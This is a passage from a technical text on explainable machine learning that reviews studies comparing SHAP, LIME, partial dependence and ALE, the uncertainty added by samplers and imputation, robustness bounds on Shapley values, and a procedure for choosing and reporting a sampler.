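Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, evaluate explanations by using them to make predictions. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves' values for a new row and compare the total with the model's output. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects (ALE) already consist of such curves. ALE curves add up the model's responses to small changes in a feature among rows with similar values of it. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer build each curve by sorting the rows into 20 ranges of the feature's values and averaging the feature's credits in each range.

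The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the rebuilt predictions explain. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average output scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves scores better than the sum of the partial dependence curves. At each feature value, the curve then equals the average output among rows with that value, and interactions between features average out to zero along every curve. If features are dependent, the curves include outputs for unrealistic combinations of feature values, and the proof no longer applies.

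The tests used 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets with four types of model. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 lower than partial dependence. On the real data, it scored 0.096 higher and did better on 12 of the 13 datasets. The best method therefore varies with whether the features are dependent.

The table shows the average scores on the real data. For the second column, Selbæk and Hammer stretched or shrank each curve to fit the model's outputs.

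| Source of the curves | Original curves | Rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Average predictions, without an explanation | – | 0.781 |

Rescaling reduced SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the gap came from the size of the curves and not their shape. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85, rescaling improved the partial dependence score by 59 per cent for neural networks but only 3.9 per cent for random forests. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that networks extrapolate to extreme values, which forests can't do. They didn't test this, but it fits the Boston house price results.

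The last row of the table is a control that averages the model's own predictions in each range of a feature and uses no explanation. Selbæk and Hammer say it does worse than every explanation method, but it does better than LIME's rescaled curves, and the others are only 0.024 to 0.042 ahead of it.

The study doesn't show that realistic sampling improves explanations. SHAP and partial dependence both used marginal replacements, and for tree-based models, path-dependent TreeSHAP scored almost the same as the marginal version. SHAP's advantage may come partly from averaging its credits over real rows, which lets the curves reflect some of the dependence between features. Selbæk and Hammer also left out a dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for one model, and they acknowledge that this removed evidence for their argument.

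In a second experiment, they damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling each curve's values, then checked whether six scores were better for the originals.

| Score | Share of comparisons in which the original won |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 32.4% |

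Infidelity gave the shuffled curves better scores in about two-thirds of cases. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate credit on a few features, and adding noise to an explanation often makes it more concentrated. Faithfulness correlation, which performed best, replaces random sets of features with their averages, so a score that uses unrealistic inputs can still detect heavy damage to an explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether faithfulness correlation can correctly rank two good explanations of a model with dependent features.

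### Errors that the sampler adds

Drawing many replacements shows how much the absent values could vary, but not how uncertain the sampler is. Research on missing data has a similar problem. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, compared filling each gap in a dataset once with filling it several times. They simulated 1,000 rows, deleted 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the values, filled the gaps and fitted models to up to 20 resampled versions of the data. They then calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for permutation importance, partial dependence and average SHAP values, and repeated everything 1,000 times.

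A correct method's intervals should contain the true value in about 950 of the 1,000 repetitions. With single imputation, they usually did so far less often, especially for SHAP and permutation importance when each missing value was replaced with the column's average. MissForest, which fills each gap once using random forests, came close to the results for complete data when 10 per cent of values were missing, but not at 40 per cent. With multiple imputation, the intervals contained the true value close to 95 per cent of the time in most settings. Golchian and Wright caution that this was partly because their imputation method overestimated the variance and their resampling underestimated it, so the two errors cancelled out.

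They also deleted 40 per cent of the values in a red wine dataset. Filling the gaps with averages raised the model's squared error only from 0.41 to 0.48, but it greatly reduced the importance of alcohol, the most important feature, and narrowed the confidence intervals.

The study concerns gaps in the data and not features that an explainer removes, but its remedy carries over. A user can fit the sampler to $m$ resampled versions of the training data, explain the same prediction with each, and combine the results with the formula for multiple imputation:

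$$V_{\text{total}}=V_{\text{within}}+\Bigl(1+\frac1m\Bigr)V_{\text{between}}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance from random draws with one sampler, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between samplers. Suppose three samplers give income 20, 24 and 28 points, each with a variance of 1. The variance between them is 16, so the total is $1+\tfrac43\times16\approx22.3$. The standard error is therefore 4.7 points, whereas a user with only one sampler would report 1 point.

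Refitting can't reveal an error that all the samplers share, and shared errors are likely where data are thin. Consider a 45-year-old who has worked for only two years, perhaps after raising children. Suppose half of such people earn at least 50,000. The loan model's average score when age and employment are kept is then 35. A sampler fitted to data with few such people will rely on others with two years of employment, who are mostly young. If only a tenth of those others earn that much, the estimated score is 23. This 12-point error makes the Shapley value for income 4 points too high and the values for age and employment 2 points too low each, and drawing more samples doesn't correct it.

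Samplers and filters can also exclude unusual people. A filter that accepts the densest 99.9 per cent of the data rejects one real person in a thousand. If that person asks for an explanation, coalitions that keep most of their features may have no acceptable completions. Realism tests that use a classifier can make this worse, because they lower a sampler's score for every strange applicant it generates but barely lower it for the rare ones it leaves out.

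### How far an explanation can move

An explanation should also stay stable when the model or the input changes slightly. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much it can move. For two models $f$ and $f'$ with $d$ features, the Shapley values satisfy

$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert_2\le2\sqrt d\,\cdot\max\lvert f-f'\rvert .$$

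With a baseline or marginal draws, the maximum covers all possible inputs. With conditional draws, it covers only inputs that occur in the data.

The proof is short. If the models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$, their averages, and therefore the coalition values, also differ by at most $\delta$. A feature's credit is an average of differences between two such values, so it can change by at most $2\delta$. Combining the changes for all $d$ features into one Euclidean distance gives the factor $\sqrt d$.

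For the models with $c=0$ and $c=4$ in the example with two equal features, the limit for conditional values is 0. The models differ by 4 on the input (1,0), so the limit for marginal values is $2\sqrt2\times4\approx11.3$. The actual distance between the marginal explanations is 1.4, so this limit can be loose.

Lin and colleagues assume that the conditional values are exact, which no fitted sampler can guarantee. Another of their results covers samplers that sometimes produce unrealistic inputs. If a share $Q$ of the completed inputs falls in a region where the models differ by at most $\delta$, and no output exceeds $B$ in size, a coalition's value can change by at most

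$$\delta Q+2B(1-Q).$$

If $\delta=0.01$, $B=1$ and 98 per cent of the inputs a sampler generates are realistic, the limit is 0.05, five times as high as for a perfect sampler. Most of that 0.05 comes from the 2 per cent of inputs that are unrealistic.

Conditional draws do worse when the input changes. Let $L$ be the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. The limit on the change in the Shapley values is then $2\sqrt d\,L$ per unit for baseline and marginal draws but $2\sqrt d\,(L+2BM)$ for conditional draws, where $M$ measures how quickly the conditional distribution changes with the kept values. For two standardised, normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives

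$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}} .$$

This is 0 for independent features, 0.58 for a correlation of 0.5, and about 11 for 0.998, the correlation between age and employment in the background rows. When features are strongly dependent, two nearly identical applicants can therefore get quite different conditional explanations, even from a smooth model. These are worst-case limits, so the real differences may be much smaller.

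### Choosing and reporting a sampler

The following procedure draws on these tests and on the reporting checklist of Sarpong and Commey.

1. Write down the question and choose the value function that answers it. If the question is how the model responds to changed inputs, use marginal draws and report how many of the composed inputs are unrealistic.
2. If the question calls for conditional draws, set aside some real rows and fit at least two samplers to the rest, one of them simple, such as a Gaussian model or a regression.
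3. Test the samplers on the rows set aside. Use a classifier, likelihood where it is available, and coverage within every group that matters to the decision. For regressions, which produce no samples, use $\mathrm{MSE}_v$. Look at some completed inputs as well.
4. Explain a model whose workings are known. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text that plants a misleading word in the training data, confirms that the classifier relies on it and checks whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Also replace the model's learned weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it mostly describes the sampler.
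5. Explain the predictions of interest with each sampler and with refitted versions of it. Treat a ranking that changes between them as unsettled. Evaluate the explanations with a test that doesn't use the same sampler.
6. Report the model output being explained, the definition of a feature, the value function, the sampler and its training data, the number of draws, the random seeds, the test results and the spread between samplers. Name the groups for which the sampler failed, and warn people in those groups that their explanations are less reliable.
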